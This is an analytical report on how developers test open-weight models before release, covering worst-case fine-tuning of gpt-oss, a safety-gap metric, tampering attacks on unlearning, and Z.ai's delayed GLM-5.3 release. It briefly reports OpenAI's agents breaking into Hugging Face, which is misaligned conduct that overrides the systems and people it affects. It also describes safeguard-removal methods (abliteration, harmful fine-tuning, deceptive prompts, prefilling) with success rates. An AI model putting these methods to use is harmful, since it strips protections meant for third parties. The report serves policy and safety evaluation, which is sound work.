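For the last test, scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves and that were not available online. They then described what went wrong when someone did a step badly, and the model had to find the mistake. This is closer to the problems of real laboratory work than recalling facts is.

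OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) ranks o3 first on practical know-how, while the research paper puts gpt-oss one point ahead. The model card used the release version of gpt-oss, so the two results are not exactly comparable, and a one-point difference means little anyway.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

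Further training helped much less in cybersecurity. The researchers trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which contestants break into deliberately vulnerable programs, and tested it on separate puzzles of professional difficulty. The trained version scored slightly higher than the original, but within the margin of error, and three percentage points below o3. No model completed an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. The research paper suggests that some succeeded with hints, while the model card says none did.

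The original gpt-oss never refused any of the cybersecurity tasks, so removing its refusals could not raise its score. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused tools or gave up on promising approaches. OpenAI had already tried to correct these general weaknesses before release, which may explain why a small amount of further training made little difference.

An attacker can also let the model try again and again. The researchers estimated the share of puzzles that a model would solve at least once in *k* attempts as

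1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and *α* accounts for the tendency of attempts on the same puzzle to fail for the same reasons. Attempts are independent if *α* is 1, and each further attempt adds less if it is lower. On this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. That may be practical for a well-funded attacker who searches published code for flaws on a private machine, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

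### The outside review and the decision to release

SecureBio also reviewed OpenAI's method, along with the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities. OpenAI gave them an early draft, unpublished details of the data and training, and a one-hour question session with its researchers. It acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked highly urgent. For example, it added training material on correcting laboratory protocols and created the test that uses unpublished protocols.

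OpenAI rejected three of the reviewers' urgent recommendations. One was to let the model attempt every test several times and select the best attempt. OpenAI had done this on some tests and expected little further gain from extending it to the rest. It also kept a protocol test that reviewers wanted to remove from its risk thresholds, and declined to calculate how far open models could provide what a hosted model refuses to. The review did change the tests, but OpenAI does not report that any reviewer repeated the fine-tuning.

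OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity, even after the additional training. The company also decided that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, because on most tests at least one existing open model scored close to the fine-tuned version.

That second decision concerned marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. The researchers gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because the company could do little once the weights were public. They accepted that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability, and said the results contributed to the decision to publish.

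The conclusion about marginal risk depended partly on timing, and gpt-oss would have looked like a larger advance if OpenAI had finished its assessment a little earlier. OpenAI started with DeepSeek R1 as its main comparison, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than R1. Before the assessment ended, Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, and OpenAI's own tests showed that both models were competitive with gpt-oss.

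OpenAI gave the rival models less help than it gave gpt-oss. It jailbroke them to get past their refusals but did not fine-tune them, and it tested Kimi K2 and Qwen3 without a browser. With the same treatment they would probably have scored higher, which strengthens the claim that gpt-oss added little.

### Measuring the safety gap

FAR.AI's researchers propose a simpler measurement that other developers could repeat. The safety gap is the difference in usable dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* estimates usable capability by multiplying accuracy by compliance:

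Safety gap = (*A*<sub>after</sub> × *C*<sub>after</sub>) − (*A*<sub>before</sub> × *C*<sub>before</sub>)

*A* is the share of WMDP multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly, and *C* is the share of openly dangerous requests that it complies with. "Before" and "after" refer to the removal of safeguards. To measure accuracy, the software selects the option that the model rates most probable, so it gets an answer even if the model would have refused. To measure compliance, the researchers generated 1,111 requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and another language model judged the responses.

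In a hypothetical example, a model answers 70% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and removing its safeguards raises compliance from 5% to 95% without changing its accuracy.

| | Accuracy | Compliance | Usable capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| With safeguards | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| Without safeguards | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.665 |

The safety gap is 0.665 − 0.035 = 0.63. The model's usable capability is 19 times higher because it now answers, not because it has learned anything new about weapons.

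The researchers applied this measure to Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They removed the safeguards by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples and, for all but the largest model, also by abliteration. Accuracy on biology rose with model size, from about 55% to 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the modified ones complied with up to 95%.

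The gap widened as the models grew. If the smallest and largest models both complied with 95% of requests after their safeguards were removed, their usable capability would be about 0.52 and 0.81. Actual compliance rates varied, but the measured gap still grew with model size. Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

All but one of the Llama models scored below 0.05 for usable biological capability with their safeguards in place. Someone who tested only the safeguarded versions would have thought the 405-billion-parameter model was about as safe as the smallest one.

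The exception was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, which complied with far more of the dangerous requests before its safeguards were removed. Its safety gap is therefore smaller, but the model is not safer, since a model that complied with everything from the start would have no gap. The gap measures how much of a model's apparent safety depends on removable safeguards, but the capability that remains after removal matters more when deciding whether to publish the weights.

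### What multiple-choice questions miss

The safety gap calculation multiplies a model's accuracy on mostly harmless questions by its compliance with harmful requests, which assumes the model is equally accurate on both. If its answers to harmful requests are worse, the calculation overstates the danger. A model that only guessed on WMDP but complied with 95% of harmful requests would still have a usable capability score of about 0.24.

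Choosing among four answers is also easier than solving a practical problem. In OpenAI's tests, every model scored above the 80th percentile of individual experts on multiple-choice questions about laboratory know-how, but none reached the median expert's score when asked to explain in their own words what was wrong with a published protocol. A high WMDP score may therefore be weak evidence that a person following the model's advice would succeed.

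Removing safeguards can also damage a model in ways that WMDP does not detect. Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of the Llama models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Abliteration had almost no effect on quality. An attacker could choose abliteration, but a tester who measured only multiple-choice accuracy would not see the difference between the two methods.

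The estimate is also too low because the toolkit doesn't give the model a web browser or train it to become better at biology, both of which OpenAI did. The toolkit's main advantage is that outsiders can run it on many models and compare the results. It is a reasonable first check, but a developer whose model scores highly would still need longer, practical tests like those OpenAI used.

### Tampering as a way of testing

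Testing a model only with prompts can also make suppressed knowledge seem gone. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. They used eight methods to suppress biology knowledge in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They saved several versions from each method and added one published by TAR's inventors, for a total of 65 models.

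Every model was attacked in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the input, and six changed the activations or weights. The table shows WMDP biology scores for the original model and the best version from four of the methods.

| Model | Before attacks | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
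| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Someone who attacked the second model only through its input would have concluded that it had lost nearly all the relevant knowledge, since 28% is barely better than guessing. Tampering restored most of that knowledge. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. The TAR model resisted tampering better but had trouble writing fluently.

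Tampering can also help a tester estimate the effect of undiscovered jailbreaks. The stronger of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues then tried attacks from the UK AI Security Institute that were kept secret from most of the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat these attacks on 60 models.

The researchers compare this with designing a building to bear several times its expected load. If a model stays safe after its weights have changed, it will probably withstand new prompts too. The comparison is useful, but the five exceptions show that fine-tuning does not guarantee an upper limit on how well new prompts can work. All 65 models also came from the same small Llama model, so the pattern may differ in other models. The tampering attacks needed less computing than the leading input attacks, so computing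 needs are unlikely to be a good reason to skip such tests.

Testers have a more direct reason to tamper with an open model than with a served one, since people will do so after release. To adapt a test plan written for a served model, testers therefore have to modify the weights, leave out external filters and allow for attackers who can try as often as they like. OpenAI similarly says in its model card that an assessment of an open release should cover a reasonable range of feasible malicious modifications.

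### Why a reassuring result may not last

A worst-case test measures the worst outcome one team achieved with its data, tools and time. The weights stay public, and later attackers may have more of all three. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that their specialist dataset was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also used simple tools, although other work had shown that better ways of dividing a task among several AI agents could improve results.

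Attackers might also restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data, though there is some evidence against a quick gain from this. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained on about twice as much biology-related material, and found similar biology scores after training both to stop refusing. But they did not test gpt-oss after training it on the missing documents, which they said might increase its capability.

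Comparison models go out of date even faster. In August 2025, the researchers wrote that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below High in cybersecurity. AISI later found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cybersecurity tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a served model released that February. Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, estimates that the best open models have trailed the best served ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

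As stronger open models appear, attackers have less reason to spend millions of dollars improving gpt-oss, so an error in its assessment matters less than it did at release. But the assessment is not evidence that the stronger models are safe, and they need their own tests.

Relying too much on marginal risk can also let danger build up gradually. Suppose ten developers publish models in turn, each scoring two points higher than the last on a test of dangerous capability. Each can truthfully say that its release changed little, even though together they raised the best available score by 20 points. OpenAI's researchers warned about this and recommended that developers consider absolute risk too.

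The developer usually also decides how much effort to put into the test. A company that wants to publish a model has an incentive to stop once the results look acceptable, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether another month of work would have changed them. There is no sign that OpenAI stopped early with gpt-oss, since it used its strongest training methods and tried several alternatives. But it withheld the modified models and most of the details, for understandable safety reasons, which makes its result difficult to check independently.

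One success is enough to show that a model can be made dangerous, but a failed attempt is only as informative as the effort behind it. A developer that reports a reassuring result should therefore say how much computing power and time the testers used, not just what kind of attacker they imagined.

### Has any developer tested how hard removal is?

In July 2026, Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism proposed that developers of leading open models should try to remove their own safeguards before release and publish the results. He wrote that he knew of no major open-weight release with a published test of this kind.

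Taken literally, this leaves out gpt-oss. Almost a year earlier, OpenAI had reported trying to remove the model's refusals and bringing the refusal rate close to 0%, so it had already published at least part of what Hadley wanted.

However, gpt-oss is not a counterexample if Hadley meant "abliteration resistance testing" to measure how difficult it is to remove a model's refusals. OpenAI did not measure that. It removed the refusals to measure what the model could do without them. It reported that one form of training worked after mild adjustment, but not how many examples, training steps or dollars this took. It also did not report trying abliteration.

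A resistance test indicates how many people could remove a model's safeguards, while a capability test indicates what the model could then help them do. A model whose refusals can be removed in a minute may pose little danger if it can't provide useful information about weapons. A more capable model might be too dangerous to publish even if removing its refusals took a month, because one person could do the work and upload the result.

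A resistance test on a model with ordinary refusal training has a fairly predictable outcome, so the capability test is more useful to a developer deciding whether to publish. The resistance test is essential if the developer believes the model would be dangerous without its safeguards but wants to publish it anyway because it believes the safeguards are hard to remove. Hadley suggests that if the safeguards can be removed and the capability is high, the right response may be a controlled release or no release.

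## How release decisions changed

A developer may keep a model's weights private, or publish them late, because it fears jailbreaks it cannot patch, even though it gives up some of the users and influence that open models attract. It may also want to sell access before other companies can host the model, or expect trouble from a government. The link to jailbreaks is clearest when the developer says it will lose control of the model after release. The link is weak when the decision merely came after a published attack, or when money or politics would explain it just as well.

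Developers kept publishing weights after researchers showed how easy it is to remove a model's refusals, but a few began testing what their models could do without refusals before releasing them. Z.ai went further in August 2026, holding back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model had become unexpectedly good at attacking software.

### Models published after the attacks were known

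Researchers demonstrated both GCG and cheap refusal removal on Llama 2 in 2023. The attacks may have affected Meta's thinking, but the company still published the larger Llama 3 models.

Meta may have concluded that its models had too little knowledge to be dangerous even without refusals. That would be a sensible reason to release them, but the company generally did not provide the figures outsiders would need to check this conclusion.

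Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested the model with its refusals removed. It said at release that it did this because it could not patch the model afterward. Nobody outside the company knows whether a worse result would have led it to withhold the weights.

The AI company Thinking Machines reasoned similarly about Inkling and Inkling-Small, two open-weight models that handle text, images and sound. According to its post *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, release is irreversible, and refusals are not a lasting safeguard because people can customise a model until its safety training is gone. The post cites both GCG and the work of Arditi and colleagues on the refusal direction, so the published attacks informed the company's reasoning. Thinking Machines also uses these attacks to argue for openness, since researchers found the weaknesses by studying open weights.

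Before release, Thinking Machines ran tests on weapons, hacking and general misuse, and on harmful prompts paired with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages. It also gave four outside organisations early access. FAR.AI examined weapons and cyberattacks, Scale AI general misuse, Handshake AI conversations with vulnerable users, and Apollo Research signs that a model might scheme against or sabotage the people in charge of it. Thinking Machines then fine-tuned copies of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its weapons and hacking tests. It reports that these copies gave no new help with dangerous tasks and performed about as well as existing open models.

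The post does not include scores or the amount of data or computing power used for fine-tuning. The training it describes aimed only at compliance, whereas OpenAI also taught gpt-oss more biology and hacking. The Inkling test was therefore probably further than OpenAI's from the worst that a capable attacker could achieve. Where the outside testers examined safeguards, they found them not meaningfully weaker than those of other open models. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because people routinely remove those models' refusals.

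Thinking Machines decided that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk, mainly because models at least as strong were already available for download. It did not consider this sufficient on its own, so it also asked whether the models' handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising them, would make harmful abilities easier to use. Neither model was among the most capable available, and the company expects the balance to change as its models approach that level. It has not yet had to apply its approach to a model that would clearly add something dangerous.

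### The government test of Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closer to posing that problem. It led the open-weight models on one index of general ability until GLM-5.3 effectively tied with it in August 2026, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In July, the US and UK AI safety institutes jointly tested K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks about attacking well-defended software.

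The most severe outcome on ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can make the target run any program. K3 did not achieve this on any task, while the most capable closed models, tested with their safeguards off, achieved it 20 times on average. Z.ai later ran ExploitBench and reported a score of 32.2% for K3, which is compatible with the earlier result because the score also counts partial progress towards an attack.

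Removing K3's refusals would not give it a skill it lacks, but further training might. The result therefore applies to K3 as Moonshot built it, not to every model someone could make from it.

The test supported publishing K3, but it does not show why Moonshot did so, since the company also had the usual commercial reasons for openness. K3's release is therefore weak evidence that jailbreaks influence release decisions in either direction.

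### Why Z.ai held back GLM-5.3

Z.ai had handled its previous model, GLM-5.2, differently. It gave the model to paying subscribers on 13 June 2026, according to Dataconomy, and published the weights three days later. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished assessing the model on 8 July, 22 days after the weights became public. It found that GLM-5.2 had cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, and that its safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits while working as an agent, carrying out a series of steps on its own. Z.ai could use the finding to improve its own service or its next model, but it was too late to reconsider the release.

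On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. In The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had previously given safety publicly as the reason for delaying an open release. He called the delay a sign that Chinese developers were managing the risks of open weights in a more sophisticated way. Concordia AI had co-written a risk management framework for open models with Z.ai, so Wagner was not an entirely independent observer.

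According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai also acknowledged in a post on X that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. Removing refusals is one such modification, so the link to unpatchable jailbreaks is fairly direct. But Z.ai's main concern was the model's capabilities. Earlier GLM models also had removable refusals, and Z.ai had still published GLM-5.2 within days.

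The table uses scores from Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* model card to show how much the model had changed. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws in software, while ExploitBench and ExploitGym test whether it can turn flaws into working attacks.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed within six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 |

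The model card calls the Anthropic model Claude Fable 5. The Standard attributes the same scores to Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations. Nobody had independently verified Z.ai's results when the company announced them.

On these figures, GLM-5.3 was about as good as the best closed models at finding flaws and considerably worse at exploiting them. But it improved most over GLM-5.2 in exploitation, which matters more when deciding whether to release weights. A defender can use a list of flaws to fix them, while a finished exploit is more immediately useful to an attacker, although defenders also write exploits to confirm that a flaw is real.

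Z.ai wrote in the model card that cyber capability had developed "faster than we expected". Axios reported that the company had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The company apparently did not plan for the model's ability to exploit them to grow even faster.

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of the improvement came from post-training, the training that follows the first and longest phase. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since June, so anyone with enough computing power, skill and suitable training exercises could have tried to improve it in the same way, even with GLM-5.3 withheld. Few outsiders could match Z.ai's training programme, so the delay still kept most people from getting the finished skill. The increase from 24.4% to 54.4% in two months shows how much further training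 can add to a model that is already public, and a worst-case fine-tuning test has to account for gains of this kind.

### What changed during the two weeks

At first, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) recorded that the weights were still missing from Hugging Face and the Chinese platform ModelScope on 18 August. Z.ai opened the API on 19 August at the same price as GLM-5.2, according to TMTPost's *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？*, a Chinese business article on the model's muted reception. It published the weights on 28 August, exactly two weeks after the announcement.

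The company described several layers of protection for GLM-5.3. Most of them work only while Z.ai runs the model.

| Protection | On Z.ai's own service | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of risky requests | Z.ai runs the screening | The person running the copy can leave it out |
| Monitoring of the model's work | Z.ai watches for misuse | Z.ai sees nothing |
| Verified users only for the most sensitive cyber functions | Z.ai decides who qualifies | Z.ai cannot exclude anyone |
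| Training to reject malicious tasks | Part of the weights | Part of the weights, but people can remove it |

The row on verified users shows the difficulty best. For two weeks, Z.ai could refuse someone access to the functions it considered most sensitive, but after 28 August that person could download the model.

Z.ai may have strengthened the refusal training in *GLM-5.3*, the only safeguard it could improve for people who download the model. Users opened threads titled "More refusals than 5.2" and "Safety Maxxed to oblivion" on the model's Hugging Face discussion page. A few complaints are weak evidence, and Z.ai could have added the refusals before it announced the model. The model card lists scores for coding, hacking and office work but gives no results from the security assessment, so it does not show whether the assessment found problems, whether Z.ai retrained the model in response,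 or whether the published checkpoint differs from the one its partners tested.

Cornelißen (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3*, an article on his German technology site KIberblick, that outsiders could not judge what Z.ai had achieved by delaying the release. He considered it more newsworthy that a company known for quick releases had postponed one over cyber capabilities at all.

Z.ai treated a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, differently, publishing its weights on 27 August under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence with hardly any conditions. Flash has about 320 billion parameters, less than half as many as GLM-5.3. Developers had already been using it on platforms such as OpenRouter, where Z.ai tested it anonymously as Ox Alpha. It processed 62 trillion tokens in one week, according to Global Times' *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips*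 (Zhipu AI is Z.ai's former name).

Z.ai therefore offered Flash as a service before publishing its weights, but reports of the launch describe this as a product trial and mention no delay for security reasons. Z.ai may have assessed Flash during those two weeks without announcing it, or judged the model too weak to need a separate delay. Anthropic later found that Flash could also link several exploits for known flaws into one attack, for about $20 in usage costs. If Z.ai held back the larger model because of its exploit skills, Flash needed a similar assessment, and it is easier to run on affordable hardware.

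### Other explanations for the delay

Commercial motives could explain some of this. Until Z.ai released the weights, people who wanted GLM-5.3 had to go through the company, whose coding subscriptions cost between $18 and $168 a month. After the release, other companies could host the model and compete on price. Z.ai had also given subscribers GLM-5.2 before releasing its weights, so some gap was normal. But that gap lasted three days, and a commercial explanation would have to account for why Z.ai wanted two weeks this time.

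The announcement was also good publicity, because saying that a model is too good at hacking to publish immediately advertises its abilities. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too.

GLM-5.2 came under the MIT licence. The new licence is similar but adds a condition for companies that sell access to the model, or fine-tuning of it, in a way that gives customers meaningful control. If such a company and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion in any 12 consecutive months, it must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to conduct it, noze reported.

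A security review could do some good, because a large host could expose many customers to a badly protected model. But a host's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its service is, and a small company that hosts the model with no safeguards does not need a review. The revenue threshold mainly applies to the cloud companies that could take the most business from Z.ai.

Z.ai also had political reasons to look careful. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought Chinese regulation might soon change as models like GLM-5.2 caught up with the best closed ones. According to Axios, the Trump administration also appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. A Chinese company with many Western users could expect scrutiny from both governments.

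Z.ai may also have been concerned about safety. It could have delayed the weights for commercial reasons without announcing that the model was dangerous, and the announcement gave its critics something to cite. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the GLM-5.3 launch page when he warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Governments may listen to warnings like his even though OpenAI competes with Z.ai and OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before.

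The GLM-5.3 delay is the clearest case of a developer changing its release schedule because it would lose control of the weights. Z.ai gave that reason itself, and the model's scores support it. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the two-week delay was due to safety and how much to sales or politics.

### After the weights came out

By the month after GLM-5.3's release, a start-up in Palo Alto had launched a commercial model built on it without many of the usual safeguards. Gizmodo's *While AI industry frets over safeguards, one company is building a model* reports that the company, founded in 2025, openly advertises AI that does not refuse requests. Another company could offer a less restricted version despite any refusal training Z.ai had added during the delay.

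The launch also weakens an argument that hardware requirements would keep GLM-5.3 away from most attackers. The model has about 753 billion parameters and needs about 1.5 terabytes uncompressed. Cornelißen pointed out that even the most heavily compressed version takes up 217 gigabytes and is clearly lower in quality. He argued that anyone who could afford suitable hardware could also have paid $20 for access to a closed model, so the release helped attackers less than the headlines suggested.

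A customer of a closed model has to get past its safeguards and can lose the account. Cornelißen noted that a self-hosted model has no provider to block its user. Customers who use a hosted version of an open-weight model do not need their own hardware, as Hadley had predicted for Kimi K3. The host can still monitor and ban them, so they have less freedom than people with private copies.

The licence probably does not help Z.ai here, because it permits fine-tuning, modified versions and commercial use, and the start-up is almost certainly far below the $10 billion threshold. Z.ai reserved the right to review the largest and most cautious hosts, but not the ones most likely to remove its safeguards.

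Anthropic also tested how well the published safeguards worked. The original GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. After abliteration, it refused only 6%, and Flash refused 14%. Anthropic also bypassed the safeguards without changing any weights. A deceptive prompt succeeded in 64% of attempts, and prefilling the beginning of the model's reasoning succeeded in 92%.

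These results are for the checkpoint Z.ai released after two weeks of assessment and hardening. Z.ai can still screen for such prompts on its own service, but anyone running a private copy can keep using them. The original model's high refusal rate shows that Z.ai took refusal training seriously, but the other figures show that this training does little to protect a downloaded model.

Anthropic's tests also suggest that Z.ai was right to worry about exploits. GLM-5.3 wrote complete exploits for the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Anthropic's Mythos. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. In an Anthropic test that required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%, while Kimi K3 and another open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, never succeeded.

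In Z.ai's own ExploitBench results, GLM-5.3 had been much further behind Anthropic's Mythos. The two companies may have compared it with different versions of Mythos, and they counted success differently, so the results need not conflict. Anthropic sells closed models and campaigns for regulation, which gives it an interest in making open models look dangerous. But CAISI reached a similar conclusion in late September, reporting that GLM-5.3 could fully automate exploits at a level close to that of Mythos.

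CAISI published its report about a month after Z.ai released the weights. As with GLM-5.2, the US government's public assessment came too late to affect the release. Z.ai's security partners may have privately reached similar conclusions before 28 August, but if so, Z.ai released the weights anyway.

### What a delay can achieve

The most useful thing a developer can do before publishing weights is assess how dangerous the model is and decide whether to publish it. Z.ai limited its ability to do this by announcing an approximate release date before it had finished the assessment. It could have postponed the release again, as software companies often do. But it did not say publicly what result would make it keep the weights private, so outsiders could not tell whether the model had passed.

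A delay also gives defenders time to prepare. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it opened a site for disclosing security flaws and said its GLM models had found more than 2,400, including over 1,000 of critical or high severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs and give their maintainers access for defensive work.

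Finding a flaw protects people only after the maintainers write a fix and users install it. Delaying the weights by two weeks therefore mainly protects systems whose owners act within two weeks. A hospital that updates its servers every three months would remain exposed for most of those three months after the release. It would still be better off than if nobody had found the flaw, since it would eventually receive the fix.

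During the delay, a developer still controls every copy, so it can also repair the jailbreaks that testers report. These repairs help businesses that later run the published model unmodified, but they do not make the refusals permanent. Two weeks is too short to train a new model on filtered data.

Thinking Machines proposes a longer version of the same process. A developer would first give a small group access through an API, then open the monitored service to the public, and publish the weights only if the evidence from these stages supports it. Vetted defenders would get early access so they could fix their systems, and vetted safety researchers would get white-box access to study the model's weaknesses before everyone else could.

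The proposal also includes hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train a model on their own data while the provider keeps the weights. Customers can misuse such a service more easily than an ordinary API, but the provider can still monitor them and withdraw access. Thinking Machines believes this captures most of the benefits of open weights, though it runs a hosted fine-tuning service, Tinker, and would gain if others agreed. People who need to keep sensitive data on their own machines, or who do not want to depend on one supplier, would still need the weights.

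Each stage carries some risk because it gives the model to more people who might misuse it. Thinking Machines wants the stages to move quickly because defenders lose much of their head start if comparable open models appear while a developer is still testing. Moving quickly makes it harder to investigate a model thoroughly, and the developer may feel the most pressure to finish when its competitors are about to publish.

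Unlike Z.ai's announcement, the proposal allows for models whose weights are never released. A developer could stop at any stage and keep the model on its own servers, where the developer can still respond to new jailbreaks. But Thinking Machines has not yet said what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what would make it stop. It says it will publish a more detailed framework with these conditions as it learns from Inkling and later models.

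## What developers claim about the safety of open models

Developers who publish weights make safety claims in model cards, research papers and company frameworks that set conditions for release. Most of these claims are of five kinds: that the model refuses harmful requests, that it is safe when used with a filter, that it is too weak to be dangerous even after tampering, that it adds little to what people can already get, or that whoever deploys it is responsible for its safety. A claim that is true of the released checkpoint may not hold for a copy whose refusals somebody has removed.

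Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, a model card from August 2026, contains examples of nearly all of these claims. Muse Glimmer is an open-weight model with about 30 billion parameters that can carry out tasks on a home computer. Meta made it by distillation, training it to imitate Muse Spark, a larger model that Meta runs in its own products.

| Claim | Meta's wording for Muse Glimmer | After someone removes the refusals |
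|---|---|---|
| The model refuses harmful requests | Training rewards "penalize policy violations" | False |
| It is safe with a filter | Deploy it "as part of an overall AI system with additional guardrails" | Depends on whether the filter is still running |
| Its capability is below a danger threshold | "Moderate or lower risk" | Can stay true if the tests covered tampering |
| It adds little to what exists | "unlikely to materially enable new threats upon release" | Can stay true if rival models are as capable without refusals |
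| The deployer is responsible | Developers "should perform their own safety testing and tuning" | Still applies, but does not make the copy safe |

In August 2025, OpenAI claimed that its capability rating for gpt-oss holds after tampering, having concluded that even its fine-tuned version of the model had not reached the High level. Meta does not make this stronger claim in its model card.

### Refusals and filters

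A claim about refusals describes only the published checkpoint, as Anthropic's tests of an abliterated GLM-5.3 showed.

Meta says it evaluated whether Muse Glimmer refuses harmful requests, but the model card gives no refusal rate. Its safety scores cover privacy and prompt injection. In testing, prompt injection attacks succeeded against Muse Glimmer 28.4% of the time, compared with 25.6% for a Gemma 4 model and 40.3% for a Qwen 3.6 model of similar size.

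These scores may be more useful than a refusal rate to people who download the model. Someone whose AI agent reads their email wants the agent to ignore instructions that a stranger has hidden there. They have no reason to remove that protection, though they might accidentally weaken it by fine-tuning the model. Refusals mostly protect other people from the user, who may well want to remove them.

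Safety claims based on tests with filters apply to the model and filters together. Meta tested Muse Glimmer with filters on its input and output, but the model card does not name them. The card lists four released components, none of which is a filter: the full weights, compressed weights, a small companion model that speeds up the output, and a component for reading images. Meta has published filters separately, but a business that wanted to reproduce the tested system could not tell from the card which to install.

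A model's safety rating can depend heavily on its mitigations. Meta reported in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) that the model reached its "high risk" threshold before mitigations. With several layers of mitigations in place, Meta judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and released the model without publishing its weights. If Meta published the weights, the rating before mitigations would be the better guide to the risk of misuse.

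### Capability and marginal risk

A claim that a model has low capability can remain true after its refusals are removed, but the claim is only as reliable as the worst-case test behind it. Claims about marginal risk also depend on what the developer counts as already available. Under version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, released in April 2026, a catastrophic outcome must be "net new", meaning that people could not achieve it with existing tools and "without access to general-purpose AI". Under that definition, other companies' models do not count as existing tools, so an equally dangerous rival would not improve a model's rating.

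In the Muse Glimmer card, Meta compares the model with other open models to argue that it is unlikely to enable new threats. This comparison helps to judge whether a release would add to existing risks, but it cannot show that the model is harmless.

When Thinking Machines released Inkling in July 2026, it wrote that the model was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". The company was mainly explaining why customers might still want to build their own models on Inkling, but the same point supports its argument that the release added little risk.

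Outsiders can check a developer's safety claims only if the developer publishes enough detail. In *Inkling*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the model's card was much shorter than he had come to expect from US AI companies. He found almost nothing of interest in the accompanying document on training data, which attributes the data to the open internet, public repositories and third parties. This description gives readers little help in judging what dangerous material the model may have learned.

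### Passing responsibility to deployers

Meta tells developers who use Muse Glimmer to test it for their own applications and languages. When the model can act in the real world, Meta also recommends extra precautions, such as asking a person to confirm anything irreversible. Meta makes deployers responsible for assessing and reducing the risks of any product they build that people under 18 may use.

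Much of this is sensible, because Meta cannot know whether a customer will use the model to sort invoices or to talk to teenagers, and the customer can test for the relevant problems. But these instructions only work if people want to follow them. The card also rules out uses that the Apache 2.0 licence prohibits, although that licence hardly limits how people use a model.

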